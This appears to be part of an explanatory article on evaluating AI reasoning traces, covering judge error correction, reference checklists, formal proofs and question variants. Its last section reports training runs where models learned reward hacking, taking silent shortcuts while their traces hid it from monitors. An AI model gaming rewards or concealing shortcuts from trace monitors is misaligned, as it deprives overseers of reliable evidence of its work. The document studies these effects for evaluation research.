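| Flawed reasoning | 42 | 11 | 53 |
| Sound reasoning | 75 | 672 | 747 |
| Total | 117 | 683 | 800 |

The judge flags 14.6% of the correct answers as having flawed reasoning, more than twice the true rate. Only 42 of the 117 flagged traces (36%) are actually flawed.

It's possible to correct the total if the judge's error rates are known. If p is the true share of flawed traces, the share the judge flags is

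flagged rate = 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.70p

and rearranging gives

p = (flagged rate − 0.10) ÷ 0.70

With a flagged rate of 0.146, the correction gives 0.066, which is the true share of flawed traces. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It recovers the overall rate, but it doesn't show which 42 of the 117 flagged traces are flawed or which 11 flawed traces the judge missed. Finding out what went wrong still requires reading the flagged traces.

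The correction is also sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of sound traces it flags. If the true rate is 12%, the same 117 flags imply that 3.9% of the answers have flawed reasoning. If it is 8%, the estimate rises to 9.2%. To measure a 10% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points, people would have to check about 860 sound traces, more than the example contains. That effort makes sense only if the same judge will mark many more traces of the same kind.

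For a single set of 800 traces, people might do better to estimate the share of flawed traces without the judge. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, its estimate of 6.6% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Reading 200 randomly chosen traces would give about the same margin if the readers label them correctly. The judge is more useful for finding examples of flawed traces. A reader would expect to find about eight among 117 traces chosen at random, compared with 42 among the 117 that the judge flagged.

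Long traces make the correction riskier because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a second model also has flawed reasoning behind 6.6% of its correct answers, but it writes much longer traces, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of its sound traces. The judge would flag about 24% of the model's correct answers. Applying the correction with the first model's false-alarm rate of 10% would give an estimate of 20% flawed, three times the true rate. The apparent difference between the two models would then come mostly from the length of their traces. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model and range of trace lengths. They should also measure them on traces with correct answers, since a judge that catches 80% of flaws behind wrong answers may catch far fewer behind right ones.

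### Comparing a trace with a reference

Several designs are meant to keep some of the reliability of outcome scoring while also giving some information about the steps. Zheng and colleagues, for example, gave the judge a list of the steps that a solution needs. Their lists have two to ten steps, with an average of 4.65, so the judge has a short list to check against even when the trace is long.

Scoring against reference steps may penalise a model that solves the problem in another way, and the researchers' own results suggest that this matters. A judge with the reference steps agreed less closely with human scores than one that saw only the problem and the correct answer (0.436 compared with 0.608, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is surprising because the human scorers gave up to seven of their ten points for covering the reference steps, which should have favoured the judge that had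 them. The researchers suspect that the judge without the steps was better at recognising valid alternative solutions. The penalties may also have contributed, since people took off at most one point for an early error, compared with five in the automatic score.

*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist of facts that agents must establish instead of a list of steps. The benchmark has 102 web-research questions, each requiring 12.1 intermediate conclusions on average. One question starts with a picture of a phone. The agent has to recognise an iPhone 15 Pro Max, connect its titanium frame to two aircraft, follow one of them to a museum and then to the Smithsonian Institution, and finally read a word on a shirt in a government video. An agent that mistakes the phone for a Samsung goes wrong from that point on.

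The checklist records which conclusions depend on which. One of the scores gives no credit for a conclusion unless its prerequisites are also correct, so the agent with the Samsung can't earn points by guessing later that the Smithsonian is involved. People prepare one dependency graph per question in advance, which is much simpler than drawing one for every trace.

GPT-5.5 answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, but only 34.3% of its responses were correct throughout. About nine of its 44 correct answers came from responses that lacked a required conclusion or got one wrong. The same was true of about 13 of the 33 correct answers from o3 Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent.

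An agent may know a conclusion but leave it out of its response. If an agent knew everything it needed but left out one conclusion in fifty, it would state all twelve only 78% of the time (0.98^12 ≈ 0.78), about the same as GPT-5.5's 35 out of 44. Guo and colleagues say that they evaluate the conclusions an agent states and don't claim to observe its reasoning. The checklist works well for finding where a response first departs from the facts, but it gives weaker evidence that a correct answer was lucky.

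Writing references takes expert time, so some researchers score the reasoning without them. *TRACE* (2026) scores traces using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. Seven models' accuracy on AIME 2024 ranged from 37% to 93%, but their process scores were all between 0.56 and 0.64. DeepSeek-R1 had the most correct answers but only the fourth-highest process score.

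This could mean that accuracy hides how similar the models' reasoning is, but it could equally mean that the process score reflects how an argument is laid out more than whether it's right. A process score should differ somewhat from accuracy to add anything, but the difference alone doesn't show that the score has found real flaws. To show that, the score has to be checked against traces whose errors people have already identified.

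### Making the steps part of the answer

A formal proof removes the need for a judge. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Marking is as easy and repeatable as checking a number, but a lucky answer can't pass because the program checks the whole argument. A missing justification, the flaw judges find hardest to notice, makes the proof fail.

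People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since a model could give a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. The method also applies only to problems that someone can state formally, which excludes most medical or legal reasoning. And although it guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, it is less helpful for explaining why a proof failed. The checker can identify the first line it rejects, but the mistake may have been choosing a hopeless approach 300 steps earlier. The model made that choice in ordinary text, which the checker can't verify.

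### Asking again with small changes

Another option is to ask more questions instead of reading the trace. *Humanity’s First Exam* groups its questions into families of four close variants and tests each model on them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across tries and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%.

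Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right on 97% of independent tries will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The questions also aren't typical easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries. Still, the stricter score shows differences between models that can't be seen from single answers. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting at least one try right and getting all of them right ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

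Requiring a model to answer several variants of a question correctly is a good way to expose guessing. A model that picks at random between two answers is right half the time on one question, but gets all four variants right only 6% of the time. Variants also catch a model that has memorised an answer, or that misreads the original question in a way that doesn't change its answer. The reversed questions that Arcuschin and colleagues used worked in the same way, and exposed unfaithful explanations without anyone having to find a wrong step. The length of the traces doesn't affect the score, because only the answers are scored.

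The method can't catch a faulty argument that gives the right answer every time. For example, a model that relies on a true but unproved conjecture will probably pass on every variant. When a model fails, the method doesn't show what went wrong, but it does provide a failed trace and a successful one on nearly the same question. Comparing the two is often easier than searching a single trace for an error, and Transluce used similar pairs to find the time-outs in its agent records.

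### When grading the text changes the text

All of these designs rely on the trace being evidence of how the model reached its answer. Developers can weaken that evidence if they also use judgments of the trace to train the model.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run where this happened by accident. Google wanted to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that only works on the test cases. But the penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

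According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's traces during training. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its traces would have thought it was cheating much less. Yet features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

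If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Most of the remaining 80 were still visible in the text, so the traces were still useful, but much less reliable for detecting the behaviour that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

Google also did a comparable run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the traces. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout that run. This comparison makes the result convincing because it suggests that the pressure on the text, rather than training alone, caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

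The finding concerns shortcuts, and it's less clear what happens when developers reward correct steps in mathematics. A model that learns to avoid wrong steps may reason better, because each step helps it reach the answer. But the reward depends on what the judge accepts, so if the judge tends to miss gaps in an argument, the model can score just as well by leaving them in and writing confidently despite them. The same judge would then be a poor choice for testing the trained model, because training would have favoured the flaws it misses.

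Training on judgments of the text can still improve a model's results. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the better response, with a bonus if the criticisms behind a correct choice matched a person's. These models did better than ones trained only on the choice. However, rewarding a model just for covering the person's criticisms tended to lead to reward hacking, presumably because the model could earn the reward by listing as many faults as possible.

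A developer who wants to use traces to diagnose failures can train on answers alone and judge the steps only during evaluation, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate record. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem. This resulted from a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training and isn't aimed at the content of the reasoning.
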